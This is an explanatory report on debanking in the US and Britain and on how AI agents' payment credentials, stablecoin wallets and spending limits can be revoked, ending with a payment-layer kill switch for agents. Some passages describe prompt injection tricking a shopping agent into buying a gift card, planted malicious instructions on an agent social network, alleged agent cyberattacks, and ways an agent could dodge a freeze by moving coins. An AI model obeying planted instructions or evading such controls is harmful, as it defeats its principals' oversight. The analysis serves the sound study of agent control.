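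The OCC concluded that all nine banks had reputation-risk policies without clear standards. Some tried to be more exact by scoring customers' reputations or using a decision grid for bad news coverage, but the OCC could not establish that the scores were reliable. Banks also restricted whole industries, including Arctic drilling, coal, firearms, detention facilities, tobacco and digital assets. These policies may have hurt small businesses most, because banks made exceptions that preserved lucrative relationships.

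The individual cases are more striking than the policies:

- WePay, a payment processor owned by JPMorgan, closed the accounts of several merchants that sold Trump-related goods.
- TD Bank told an organisation seeking a pandemic relief loan that its public statements about immigrants were "inconsistent with TD's values", according to The Blaze's *Feds accuse nine top banks of de-banking* (2026), an article on a conservative news site.
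- Capital One flagged a religious organisation in several reviews for its positions on abortion and gay rights and its conservative ties.
- One bank refused an educational organisation in February 2023 because it endorsed only Democrats.

JPMorgan responded that WePay's processes "did not meet our expectations" and that it had corrected them before the business closed, according to CBS News' *Top U.S. banks dropped customers over political and religious views, regulator says*. Business Standard's *Nine large banks engaged in so-called debanking, says US regulator* reported that JPMorgan also called the cases "a limited number of historical interactions" and blamed years of second-guessing by regulators for a culture of caution. Citibank and Wells Fargo referred CBS News to the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, which said the industry supported fair access.

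JPMorgan's explanation is partly right. The OCC acknowledged pressure from Congress, shareholders, activists, and state and local officials, and thought banks had also copied one another to avoid standing out. But no regulator is known to have told WePay to stop serving people who sold Trump merchandise.

The OCC did not find that any bank had broken the law, and it could not calculate how many customers the banks had debanked. It also cautioned that the number of examples from a bank doesn't show how common the problem was there. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown University, had called the preliminary findings of December 2025 a "nothing burger", according to Banking Dive, because they showed only extra scrutiny of certain industries, which was legal. The final report describes actual refusals and closures, which addresses part of his criticism but not his point about legality.

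Many banks had already replaced outright bans on industries with "heightened" reviews in 2023 and 2024, a change the OCC credited largely to the state fair-access laws. But it suspected that a customer's industry still counted heavily in those reviews. Few banks had compensated or otherwise made amends to the customers they had dropped. On the day of the report, the CFPB announced that it would investigate whether the banks had violated consumer finance laws, including those that require lenders to notify people they turn down.

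### British rules on notice and reasons

The OCC found that American banks' closure letters often explained very little. Britain has addressed this problem more directly, after the private bank Coutts decided in 2023 to close the account of Nigel Farage, a politician and leading Brexit campaigner. He obtained an internal file in which staff had written that his views did not align with the bank's values. The chief executive of Coutts's parent company, NatWest, resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a BBC journalist.

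Britain's financial regulator then asked banks and payment firms about closures, and none reported having closed an account mainly because of the customer's political views. The regulator warned that it needed to do more to verify their answers. British regulations had forbidden discrimination over political opinion in consumer payment accounts since 2015. Parliament's new rules therefore focused on how a provider closes an account.

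A UK provider that ends an open-ended contract for payment services must now give at least 90 days' notice instead of two months. It must explain its reasons in enough detail for the customer to understand them, and say how to complain, including to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The rules took effect on 28 April 2026 but apply only to contracts made from that date, so they do not yet help a bank's long-standing customers.

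A provider can end service sooner if it reasonably suspects that the customer is using the service for serious crime, or if another law requires it to stop. It must also withhold reasons that would unlawfully alert a suspect to an investigation. These exceptions are necessary because a fraudster could empty many victims' accounts in 90 more days of service, but a provider could also use them to conceal a weak decision.

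| Measure | Whom it binds | What a refused customer gains |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Federal agencies | A possible review by a regulator, but no right to sue |
| US reputation-risk rule | FDIC and OCC examiners | Protection from some official pressure on the bank |
| FTC letters | Nobody beyond the existing FTC Act | A possible FTC case over a broken promise or unfair cutoff |
| British notice rules | Banks and other payment firms | 90 days, reasons and a route to complain, with exceptions |

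The British approach does more for accountability, while the American one focuses on legitimacy by trying to specify which reasons for closing an account are unacceptable. Customers probably need both, because a ban on political closures is hard to enforce if the bank doesn't have to say why it closed the account, and 90 days' notice doesn't help much if every other bank refuses the customer for the same reason.

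### Has one political use replaced another?

Critics can reasonably object that the Trump administration has taken over the power it complained about. Trump has a personal interest because he sued JPMorgan and its chief executive for $5 billion in January 2026 over his closed accounts. He had also dismissed two Democrats from the FTC, which normally has five members but had only two when Ferguson sent his letters. Ferguson's evidence against PayPal came from press reports, several of them in conservative outlets. In June 2026 the Justice Department sent subpoenas to several of the largest banks over politically motivated debanking, according to PYMNTS's *Feds Subpoena Wall Street Giants in Widening Debanking Investigation* (2026). The department was making banks wary of refusing some customers with the same tool it had used during Operation Choke Point to discourage them from serving certain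 customers.

Officials now discourage debanking with methods similar to those once used to pressure financial companies into dropping business. FDIC officials once told a bank that it could not bid for failing banks unless it gave up tax refund loans, and the OCC now considers debanking when a bank applies for a licence. In their letters, Ferguson and Sheriff Dart both mentioned legal consequences without proving a violation. The same administration imposed the sanctions that led to a judge of the International Criminal Court losing his cards and his PayPal account, so its opposition to financial exclusion is selective.

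Supporters can reasonably reply that Dart wanted to stop publication, whereas Ferguson asked companies to keep serving people, which silences nobody. Ferguson wrote publicly, under a statute that his agency enforces, and the companies can contest any case in court. The order and the reputation-risk rule don't distinguish between left and right, and the OCC reported a refusal that harmed a group supporting Democrats.

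The objection is weakest against the reputation-risk rule, which stops all examiners, including those appointed by Trump, from criticizing banks on a vague ground. The rule would protect an abortion clinic as much as a gun shop. The FTC letters and the licensing policy are more open to abuse because they give officials new discretion. An official has to decide which refusals were political, and can pursue banks that drop his allies while ignoring those that drop his opponents. Neutral wording can't prevent this, but publishing each decision with its reasons would make it easier to notice.

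### Liable for serving, liable for refusing

Payment companies also face penalties for serving risky merchants. In September 2026 the processor Humboldt Merchant Services agreed in a settlement with the FTC to pay $12 million and accept a permanent ban on serving merchants with a heightened risk of fraud, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Blocks Humboldt From High-Risk Merchants in $12 Million Settlement* (2026).

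In another case, a processor and four affiliates settled with the FTC for $4.85 million over payments for a company that used fake virus warnings to sell computer repairs, mostly to older people. The FTC alleged that the processor had spread the company's transactions across many accounts to keep its chargebacks below the card networks' limits, and had continued after a network fined the processor. Ferguson and fellow commissioner Mark Meador wrote that a processor can be liable if it knew of the fraud, should have known, or deliberately avoided finding out, according to National Law Review's *FTC Announces Settlement and Articulates Knowledge Standard for Payment-Processor Liability*. Visa faces a similar risk in the Pornhub lawsuit, where its knowledge of the site's abuses is part of the case against it.

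Suppose a processor serves a shop that sells vitamins and campaigns against vaccination. Customers start disputing charges, and some say the pills never arrived. If the processor keeps the account and the shop turns out to be fraudulent, the FTC could say the processor ignored clear warnings. If it closes the account and the shop was just slow at shipping, the owner will say the processor objected to his politics. The processor has the best defence if it applied the same chargeback limit to every vitamin seller and kept a record. But it may have to decide before it knows whether the shop is fraudulent, and Mastercard gives it only 72 hours to investigate a suspected scam.

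Secrecy rules make the dispute worse. US banks must report suspicious activity to the government and may not tell the customer, which is one reason closure letters are so vague. In September 2026 the OCC and other agencies clarified that a bank can generally discuss the underlying transactions with the customer, as long as it doesn't reveal that a report exists. So the bank could ask the vitamin seller about the missing parcels. A nervous bank may still say nothing, because it could commit a crime by revealing a report but usually not by explaining a closure poorly.

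The two duties conflict more in practice than in principle. Ferguson did not ask companies to serve fraudsters, and evidence of fraud is a good defense against a charge of political bias. But the FTC has repeatedly made processors pay for serving bad merchants, and it has not yet made any of the four companies pay for refusing a good one. A cautious processor would probably still drop a small, doubtful seller, though it might now hesitate to drop one with a political following.

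## Payment credentials for AI agents and how they are revoked, 2025–2026

The American and British limits on debanking protect people and businesses that hold accounts. An AI agent usually has no account and spends through the account of the person or business it acts for. Cancelling one substitute card number may be enough to stop it. But a network could also withdraw its approval from a developer's product, which would stop all of the product's users from paying through it.

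Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay on 29 April 2025, and Visa announced Intelligent Commerce the same week. Both programmes give an AI agent its own token with limits attached, so the agent never needs the principal's real card number.

### Buying shoes with an agent token

Suppose a cardholder wants an AI agent to buy her a $120 pair of running shoes. Visa describes the steps for such a purchase on its developer site but warns that the product is still in development.

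To let an AI agent buy things for her, a cardholder first enrols her card. Her bank confirms her identity, and she creates a passkey, a cryptographic key on her phone or computer that she typically unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. Visa then issues a token that works only when that agent is buying something for her, so a second agent would need its own.

Once she has chosen the shoes, she approves the purchase with her passkey, and Visa records her instruction. The agent requests payment credentials from Visa for that shop and that amount. It submits them to the shop, if necessary by filling in the ordinary guest checkout form. The payment then goes through the acquiring bank and the network to the issuing bank, as usual.

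Visa checks that the agent's request for credentials matches the instruction the cardholder approved, and that the shop's authorisation request matches the agent's request. The first check should fail if an attacker takes over the agent and asks for more than the cardholder approved, and the second should fail if the shop tries to charge more than the agent requested. The issuing bank can still decline a payment that passes both checks.

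The second comparison works only if Visa can tell that both requests refer to the same shop. An agent might identify the shop by its web address, while the acquiring bank uses a merchant number registered to a parent company. Visa's list of supporting services that still have to be available includes a way to link the two identifiers.

Neither comparison shows that the agent bought the right thing. It could order the wrong size, or a malicious web page could trick it into buying a $120 gift card from the same shop. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents pay each other over blockchains, calls this misuse under valid authorisation. In September 2025 Mastercard (2025) said it was working with the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, on a credential that confirms the product as well as the amount and merchant. This would probably catch the gift card, but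 it could catch the wrong size only if the cardholder's instruction specified the size.

The *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payment company that Visa owns, includes an optional step for cancelling a purchase that the consumer abandons before the payment credentials have been used. The agent sends the cancellation. This works when a shopper changes her mind, but it is a poor way to stop a malfunctioning agent, because the faulty program has to send the message. Someone would have to cancel the token instead.

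### How a shop recognises an agent

Many online shops block automated visitors, because bots scrape prices, test stolen cards and buy up scarce goods. A shop that wants to sell to AI agents has to tell them apart from these bots. In October 2025 both networks announced ways to do this, Digital Commerce 360 reported.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, each approved agent gets its own key for signing requests to shops. The shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains that a valid signature shows that the request came from the agent and that nobody altered it on the way. To confirm that Visa approves of the agent, the shop also compares the signature with Visa's registry, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

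Mastercard's system uses the same underlying technology, Web Bot Auth, from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Mastercard's *Agentic commerce framework* describes how a content delivery network, the service that handles a website's incoming traffic, can check agents before they reach the shop, letting in those Mastercard has approved and blocking untrusted traffic. The shop doesn't have to install new code, and the agent enters its token code in the ordinary card fields.

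An agent that loses the payment network's approval might therefore be unable to open a shop's pages, even to compare prices. The content delivery network becomes another company that can stop an agent.

In New Zealand's first Agent Pay purchase, an agent bought cinema tickets with a Westpac debit card. Mastercard reported that the issuing bank, acquiring bank and merchant could all see that an agent was paying. An issuing bank could use this information to set a lower limit for agents than for people, or to decline all charges made by agents.

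Mastercard promises in product documentation, quoted in PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people*, that "only registered agents can transact". This can be true only within Agent Pay, because a cardholder can also give an unregistered agent her ordinary card number to enter in a checkout form. That purchase looks to her bank much like one she made herself, and the bank could stop it only by declining the charge or canceling her card.

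### Who admits, scores and removes agents

On 10 June 2026 Visa (2026) announced three services. Agent Score rates merchants' websites, not agents, on whether agents can navigate them and complete tasks there. The Agentic Directory lists agents and merchants that Visa has verified as legitimate. The third service, a "token assurance signal", comes closest to a score for an agent. Visa evaluates how a token was set up and how its user has behaved, then sends issuing banks a measure of how far to trust each transaction.

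The announcement contains no criteria for entry to the directory beyond being "legitimate", no grounds for removal and no appeal process. It also has no information on whether developers or cardholders can see or correct the assurance signal. This could matter a great deal to a cardholder whose agent makes many small, unusual purchases for good reasons, because her bank may decline them without knowing why the signal was low.

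In September 2025 Mastercard introduced Agent Sign-Up, which lets developers identify their agents and get access to Mastercard's products. The announcement listed no grounds for refusal or removal.

| Service | Who or what it covers | Who decides | Published grounds for removal or a low score | Published appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa Agent Score | Merchants' websites | Visa and its partner New Generation supply the test | Whether agents can navigate, understand and use the site | None in the announcement |
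| Visa Agentic Directory | Agents and merchants | Visa | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Visa token assurance signal | Individual tokens | Visa supplies the signal, and issuing banks decide what to do with it | How the token was set up and used | None in the announcement |
| Mastercard Agent Sign-Up | Agents | Mastercard | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
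| Mastercard Agent Pay for Machines | Agents that make small automatic payments | Not stated in the announcement | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |

Developers deciding whether to build on these programmes, and cardholders whose agents stop working, can't learn the removal procedure from the press releases. The networks' rulebooks or contracts with developers may contain it. For merchants, Mastercard does publish its grounds for a listing on MATCH, its database of terminated sellers.

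Control over tokens gives the networks a strong position whatever the contracts contain. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* argues that the companies issuing tokens are positioning themselves to govern how agents buy things, because every purchase needs an approved credential. Consumers may switch between AI assistants, but the approval system stays the same. The Paypers' *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce Connect for agentic payments* describes a Visa service, then in a pilot, that handles tokens and spending controls for agents' payments with both Visa and non-Visa cards.

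### Payments too small and fast for a person to watch

Agents also buy services from other programs, such as a database search or a few seconds of computing time. Each can cost less than a cent, and an agent may need thousands of them. Zhang and colleagues consider Agent Pay poorly suited to these purchases because each payment needs a separate authorisation.

Mastercard (2026) announced a service for such payments, Agent Pay for Machines (AP4M), on the same day as Visa's new services. Its first participants and supporters include Coinbase, Stripe, Cloudflare and Checkout.com. In one of Mastercard's examples, a woman opening a flower shop gives an agent a budget, and the agent buys a domain name, hosting, images and checkout pages from different providers.

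Mastercard divides the service into four parts. Every agent gets a credential that others can recognise, using Verifiable Intent, an open standard for verifying agents' transactions. The organisation using the agent sets spending limits and rules, which software enforces. Verified participants can then trade with each other, and Mastercard supports guaranteed settlement by card, bank account or stablecoin (a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency).

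Automatic spending limits are more useful here than a person with a cancel button. Suppose an agent makes 50 payments a second at $0.002 each, or $6 a minute. A fault makes it choose a service that costs $0.20 instead, and its owner notices after ten minutes. By then it has made 30,000 payments and spent $6,000 instead of $60. A limit of $10 a minute would have held the total to about $100 without anyone watching.

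A spending limit applies equally to useful and useless payments, and an agent controlled by an attacker could spend the full amount every minute until someone stopped it. Mastercard's announcement explains how organisations set limits but not who can suspend an agent's credential across the whole system.

### Five levels of a stop

A principal, a bank and a network may all want to stop an agent, but they can act at different levels. The table lists what each could do on the card networks.

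| What stops | Who can stop it | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| One payment | The principal, before the agent uses the credentials; the merchant, network or issuing bank, when the charge arrives | The seller loses a sale |
| One token | The issuing bank, the network or the agent's developer | The principal's other purchases through that agent |
| One agent | The network, by withdrawing approval; the developer, by switching it off | Everyone who uses that agent |
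| One developer's agents | The network or the developer | All the developer's customers and any business built on its agents |
| All agents | The network; an issuing bank for its own cardholders; a merchant for its own shop | Everyone who pays through approved agents |

Companies already have well-tested tools for cancelling a single token, because phones have used tokens for years. In an example from Mastercard's *Token Life Cycle Management*, a cardholder reports a lost phone and her bank suspends the tokens on it to prevent further transactions. Enfuce, which provides card systems to other firms, confirms in *Token lifecycle management via API* that an operation on one token does not affect the card or its other tokens. SoFi Tech Solutions' *Token Lifecycle Management* describes how its clients can suspend, resume or delete individual Mastercard tokens, giving a reason each time.

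These guides cover tokens in general, and Visa lists similar functions for agent developers. When an agent has gone wrong for one user, disabling that user's token for the agent is probably the best way to stop it. She can still use her card, and other people can still use the agent. But if she was relying on the agent to pay for a hotel that night, it can't pay and she loses the hotel.

At the next level, the network withdraws approval from a whole agent. This affects many more people, because one "agent" may be a product with millions of users. If attackers find a way to make a shopping agent buy from fake shops, cancelling one victim's token won't protect the others, so withdrawing the agent's approval could be sensible, though it would also block payments for people whose agents were working properly. Even after the developer fixes the fault and reopens the service, the agent still needs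 the network to restore its approval.

Stopping all of one developer's agents could cause even more disruption. Visa partners with OpenAI to provide payments within OpenAI's products, and if Visa withdrew that access, all of OpenAI's customers would lose it at once. Visa and Mastercard can also act through the companies that store tokens. The terms of Cybersource's *Token Management Service* require users to make reasonable efforts to delete any or all of their network tokens if the network asks. This requirement could apply to a developer that stores its customers' tokens through Cybersource, although it wasn't written specifically for agents.

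Neither network has announced a way to stop every agent. Both could presumably refuse to issue credentials for agent tokens, since every approved agent depends on them. But this wouldn't stop agents that use ordinary card numbers or don't use cards at all, so it would mainly affect developers who had registered.

### Paying with a private key

Stablecoins let an agent pay without a bank account or card. They are entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers maintain. Each holder has an address, similar to an account number, and a private key. Anyone who has the key can authorise payments from that address.

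Coinbase developed a protocol called x402 for such payments, named after the web's rarely used "402 Payment Required" message. Suppose an agent wants a weather forecast that costs one cent:

1. The agent requests the forecast from a website.
2. The website replies with the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs a payment with its private key and repeats the request with the payment attached.
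4. The website verifies the payment and sends the forecast.

The agent can submit the payment to the blockchain itself or give the signed payment to a facilitator, a company that submits it and may cover the network's fee. If a facilitator refuses, the agent can try another or submit the payment directly if the website allows it.

How easily the principal can stop the agent depends mainly on who holds the key. Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to give an agent limited spending power. The principal can let the agent's address spend up to a set amount from her own address, such as $50, and later reduce that allowance to zero. She can also use a programmable wallet, which checks each payment against rules such as a daily limit before allowing it. Both work much like an agent token, because she can withdraw the agent's permission and keep her money.

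The principal loses this control if she sends the money to an address whose key only the agent has. No bank can decline the agent's payments, and she can't cancel them. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, points out that a software agent must go through account opening and identity checks before it can act in traditional finance, whereas software-controlled addresses can already use many blockchain services without an account. The principal may therefore have no company to call if the agent misbehaves. If she had kept a copy of the key, she could move the money herself, but only before the agent spent it.

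### What the issuer can freeze

The company that issues a stablecoin can often still intervene. Circle, which issues USDC, can add an address to a blocked list in the coin's code without having the private key, and any transfer to or from that address then fails. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, can also destroy the coins at a frozen address and issue replacements elsewhere.

The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, allows companies to issue payment stablecoins in the US only if they have the technical means to obey "lawful orders" and do obey them. These orders can require an issuer to freeze, seize or destroy coins or block their transfer. An order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency, identify the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity, and be open to review or appeal. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

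An order against one agent at a known address could meet these conditions. An order against one developer's agents would require the government to find their addresses, which the developer might not know if its customers created them. An order against all AI agents probably couldn't be specific enough, because an address doesn't show whether a person or a program controls it.

The act sets a minimum, and issuers can freeze more than the government orders. In December 2023 Tether announced that it would voluntarily freeze addresses belonging to people on the US sanctions list. Informal pressure could work on an issuer much as it did on Visa and Mastercard, with fewer companies in between.

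Freezing money held by software has a precedent. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that obscured where cryptocurrency came from, and Circle froze about $75,000 of USDC at the program's addresses. Ordinary users waited until November 2024 for a federal appeals court to rule that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned or could change the part of the program at issue. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

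Before the issuer acts, an agent with its own key can create a new address in a fraction of a second and move its coins there, or exchange them for ether, the Ethereum blockchain's main currency, which no issuer can freeze. Even after a freeze, it can sell services and take payment at a new address. But it can't spend the frozen coins, and if the sellers it needs accept only USDC, it will have to acquire more and risk another freeze. The issuer is still a chokepoint for agents that need such sellers, though a weaker one than a card network is for a shop.

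If a wallet company keeps many customers' coins at one address, freezing that address because of one agent also freezes the other customers' coins.

### The $200 hotel payment

All of these controls can act too late to stop a payment that has already been sent. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of a travel business whose agents book flights and hotels. The hotel agent asks the business's payment service to pay $200. The service authorises the payment and sends it to an outside payment provider, but no reply arrives in time, so the business pauses the agent.

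Pausing the agent prevents new requests, but it doesn't recall the $200. The payment may be waiting in the provider's queue and go through minutes later. Or it may already have gone through, with only the reply lost. Before closing the books on the trip, the business has to answer two questions:

- Can any more payments happen under permission it has already given?
- Which payments have actually happened?

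Whether anything more can happen and what has already happened are separate questions. If the provider has paid the hotel and the reply is lost, nothing more can happen, but the business doesn't know that it has spent the money. If it then books the hotel again, it may pay twice.

Nandi and colleagues propose three rules for the payment service. It must record each payment in a permanent journal before permitting it. It must be able to raise a "fence", after which it accepts no new entries and grants no new permissions. Then it must wait until every permission has either led to a payment or been irreversibly cancelled, and get a truthful outcome for every journal entry.

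The argument uses three sets. *J* contains the payments in the journal, *R* those that are still permitted, and *E* those that have happened. All three start empty. A payment can enter *R* only if it is already in *J*, and *E* only from *R*. Cancelling a payment removes it from *R* and adds nothing to *E*. So whatever the order of events, every payment that has happened or is still permitted is in the journal (*R* ∪ *E* ⊆ *J*).

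Once the fence is raised, *J* can no longer change. If *R* is then empty, no more payments can enter *E*, which answers the first question. If the service also has the true outcome of every payment in *J*, it can determine exactly what is in *E*, which answers the second. The table traces the flight and the hotel.

| Stage after the fence | Could still happen (*R*) | Has happened (*E*) | What the business knows |
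|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel payment is still waiting | Hotel | Flight | It has paid for the flight; the hotel is unresolved |
| The provider pays the hotel and the reply is lost | Nothing | Flight and hotel | The same as before |
| The service checks with the provider | Nothing | Flight and hotel | It has paid for both, so it can close the books |

The team wrote the proof in Lean, a program that checks every logical step. To test whether the assumptions were needed, they removed eight of the assumptions one at a time, and Lean rejected all eight altered proofs. They also constructed a case in which a payment goes through despite the fence because the service had already granted permission.

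### What the proof covers

The mathematics is fairly simple, and the paper's more practical contribution is a working payment service built to these rules. Nandi and colleagues tested it against a simulated payment provider, using 864 combinations of event order, lost replies, abandoned requests and restarts. The service resolved 768 and correctly left the other 96 open.

Another test used five simple programs in place of agents, each in eight cases. One program sent a single request per case, while another kept retrying and sent 20 requests in total. Each caused eight attempts to collect money and four payments, because the service records that it is sending a payment before it does so and refuses to send it again. However, retrying did not reveal the outcome. Programs that made the service check with the provider resolved six of the eight cases, and the other two were still pending.

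A test with several parts of the service running at once exposed a bug. One part read that a payment was still waiting, then paused while another recorded that the payment had finished. When the first part submitted its old reading, the service treated the two reports as a contradiction, though each was accurate when made, and would not close the books. This happened in six cases. The team fixed the bug by making each part finish reading and recording before another could start, which adds some delay if the provider is slow.

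None of this shows that a real provider meets the paper's conditions. The proof assumes that the provider reports accurately and that a cancelled payment can never become active again. It also treats each payment as a single, full charge, so it doesn't cover refunds or partial charges. The proof applies to the mathematical model, while the evidence that the Python service follows it comes from tests.

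Cancelling an agent token prevents new authorisations, but a hotel can normally still collect a charge that the issuing bank has already approved. Similarly, switching off an agent that uses x402 doesn't cancel a payment it has already signed, and a facilitator may be able to submit that payment until it expires. The stablecoin issuer can block the payment by freezing the agent's address, but the payment could still go through if the issuer lifts the freeze before the payment expires.

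Spending limits need similar care. Nandi and colleagues handle them in another part of their software, which the proof doesn't cover. In their example, an agent has claimed a $300 allowance from a $500 trip budget. Cancelling the allowance stops further use of it, but the service keeps the $300 reserved because some of it may already have been spent. If the service released the $300 at once, a second agent could spend it again and take the trip over budget.

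The hardest condition for a business to meet is probably routing every payment through the one service. In a simulation, the team compared two runs with identical service records. The provider had collected 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other, because an extra payment had bypassed the service, and no check of the records could have revealed the difference. A business that pauses its hotel agent and closes its books therefore also has to know about every other way the agent could pay, including an old access key or a card number saved in a browser.

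## What the cutoffs imply for a payment-layer kill switch for AI agents

A business can pause its own agent, but it may not notice a problem or may not want the agent to stop. In those cases, a payment-layer kill switch would let the networks, banks, processors and stablecoin issuers that move the agent's money stop it. These companies have long cut off people and businesses but have little experience of stopping agents, so most lessons about agents have to be inferred from that history.

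### The case for letting payment companies hold the switch

*Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, a blog by Bank of England staff, argues that if agents come to rely on systems such as Visa, Stripe and SWIFT (the messaging network for international bank transfers), withdrawing access could work as a de facto kill switch. Enforcement could be imperfect as long as it was centralised enough to make bad behaviour difficult. The post suggests a two-tier financial system, in which people keep their present freedom and agents face separate rules.

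Agents seem to need these systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 several start-ups that began with stablecoin-only payments for agents were adding card networks and banks. Skyfire, for example, had just added Visa and was about to add Mastercard. Discussions were also under way to add traditional payment methods to x402, the stablecoin protocol. "Most people don't have a stablecoin wallet," said Visa's Rubail Birwadker. Visa has a financial interest in that claim, but the start-ups' decisions support it.

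A card network can also cancel an agent's permission everywhere at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, explains why this is hard when agents deal with other organisations' agents. If no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential, nobody can reliably announce that it is no longer valid. Designers work around this by making credentials expire quickly, which suits long-running agents badly. Card networks avoid the problem because every payment with an agent token goes back to the network for authorisation. Once the network cancels the token, the next payment fails wherever the agent tries it.

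Payment companies would also have better evidence than they had in most past cutoffs. Visa had to form an opinion about a publisher's whole conduct to judge WikiLeaks, but it can judge a shopping agent by comparing the payment with an instruction the cardholder approved. Visa's *AI agents and security* argues that, after an agent makes a purchase, financial institutions and their business customers should be able to trace every decision point. Such records could help a wrongly stopped user as much as they help the company.

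The last argument is that payment companies already screen transactions for fraud. Banks decline suspicious charges within seconds, far faster than a court could act, and the FTC has pursued processors that ignored fraud. These companies will therefore stop some agents whether or not anyone adopts a kill switch. It is harder to decide how far this power should extend beyond protecting the person whose money the agent spends.

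### The case against

Automated payment screening already makes crude mistakes about people. An EFF article on payment companies describes how PayPal suspended a customer who had ordered a T-shirt of the heavy metal band Isis, presumably because its system confused the band with the terrorist group. Venmo, a payment app, automatically blocked payments with "Isis" or "Iran" in the description, even if the customer was paying for kebabs, and released the money only after extensive paperwork.

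Agents might cause more of these mistakes, because fraud systems were trained on how human shoppers behave. Chargebacks911, which handles payment disputes, predicts this in The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce*. The company sells software for the problem, but its reasoning is plausible, because an agent that compares 40 shops in a minute and pays immediately looks much like a bot testing stolen cards.

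EFF's main complaint is that private agreements and undocumented policies decide who can be paid. It cites online tobacco sales in the US, which payment companies effectively ended under a "voluntary" 2005 agreement with law enforcement, without a law or court judgment. It also says that the card networks refuse regulated Canadian pharmacies that require prescriptions, while rogue pharmacies get accounts by lying about what they sell. EFF was writing about human buyers and sellers, but the pharmacy example suggests a similar problem with agents. Registering an agent gives the network something to cancel, but a developer can avoid this by having users paste their ordinary card numbers into the agent. The switch would therefore work best on developers who cooperate.

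In November 2026 JPMorgan Chase, the largest US credit card issuer by purchase volume, was already blocking AI agents that tried to shop with card numbers customers had given them, according to Mint's *AI bots are using credit cards. Banks are racing to keep up*. Agents could use Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup cards if the customer allowed it. JPMorgan's concern is reasonable, because an ordinary card number has none of the limits of an agent token. But executives at other large banks told the reporters that spotting these bots was difficult or even impossible, so the block probably misses some agents and could stop some purchases made by people.

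If JPMorgan refused a customer's AI agent, she could use another bank's card, but she would have no such choice if Visa and Mastercard both refused it. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* reports that the networks want to control who gives AI permission to pay. If they succeed, an official who wanted to stop a category of agents would have to persuade only a few companies, as lawmakers' staff did with WikiLeaks. Mint reports that the US Treasury is already asking banks about frameworks for AI and payments. Such questions are normal, and nothing suggests that the Treasury has sought a cutoff. But some of the FDIC supervisors' ordinary conversations with banks turned into pressure over payday lending.

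### How agents differ from merchants

*Priceless* found that complaints about counterfeit software worked because merchant accounts were scarce and slow to replace. An agent's means of payment may be much easier to replace.

| | Merchant account | Agent token | Self-created stablecoin address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | The acquiring bank checks the business and searches MATCH | The issuing bank confirms the cardholder, and the network approves the agent | None |
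| Time to get another | At least five days in the spam study of 2011, often weeks | Probably minutes if the bank and network already know the cardholder and agent; unpublished for a new agent | A fraction of a second |
| What the target loses | Future card sales, and perhaps months of reserves | Purchases through that agent, while the principal keeps the money | Any coins the issuer freezes |

Cancelling an agent's payment token should work well when the agent has malfunctioned, because its principal will usually want it stopped and won't help it get a new token. A principal who wants the agent to continue can enrol another card, give the agent an ordinary card number or send cryptocurrency to a new address. Other companies may also help. Stripe gets agents' purchases through with a one-time virtual card, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, although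 merchants complain that these cards cost more to accept. Michael Spelfogel, whose company Cardless is working on agent payments, told Mint that banks could "slow this down for a year or two" but couldn't stop people.

Agents are even easier to replace. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per person. Cancelling agents one at a time would be like taking down the spammers' web addresses while leaving their merchant accounts open.

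Reid and colleagues suggest tying each agent to a verified principal, with at most one root credential per person. This would make the means of payment scarce again, because a stop could follow the person from one agent to the next. But it would also make mistakes more serious. Mastercard's MATCH list is hard to evade because it can match on an owner's name and address, which is also why a wrong entry can do so much damage. A stop on a single token does little harm if it is mistaken, but it is easy to evade.

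If many agents are paying a fake shop, it may be best to cut off the shop. It still needs a merchant account, and closing that account protects every agent and human customer at once. Payment companies have routinely cut off payees this way for two decades, and doing so requires no new power over agents.

### Harm without a payment

Cyberattacks reported in 2026 cast doubt on Bank Underground's claim that AI systems without financial access can't act at a meaningful scale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November after several alleged attacks involving its agents and models, including a July incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

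Attacks of this kind probably don't depend on payments. An agent that its developer is testing already runs on computers the developer pays for, so it has no obvious need to buy anything before it attacks another company's systems. Cancelling its agent token would then not stop the attack. The networks could in theory refuse all of the developer's payments, but this would harm its customers without shutting down the computers that run the agent. The remedies for such failures lie mostly with the developer.

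Other misbehaviour also bypasses the payment system. Reid and colleagues cite an assessment that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant malicious instructions on Moltbook. These can be instructions to follow an account, promote a post or run a command containing the agent's own access codes, none of which requires a payment.

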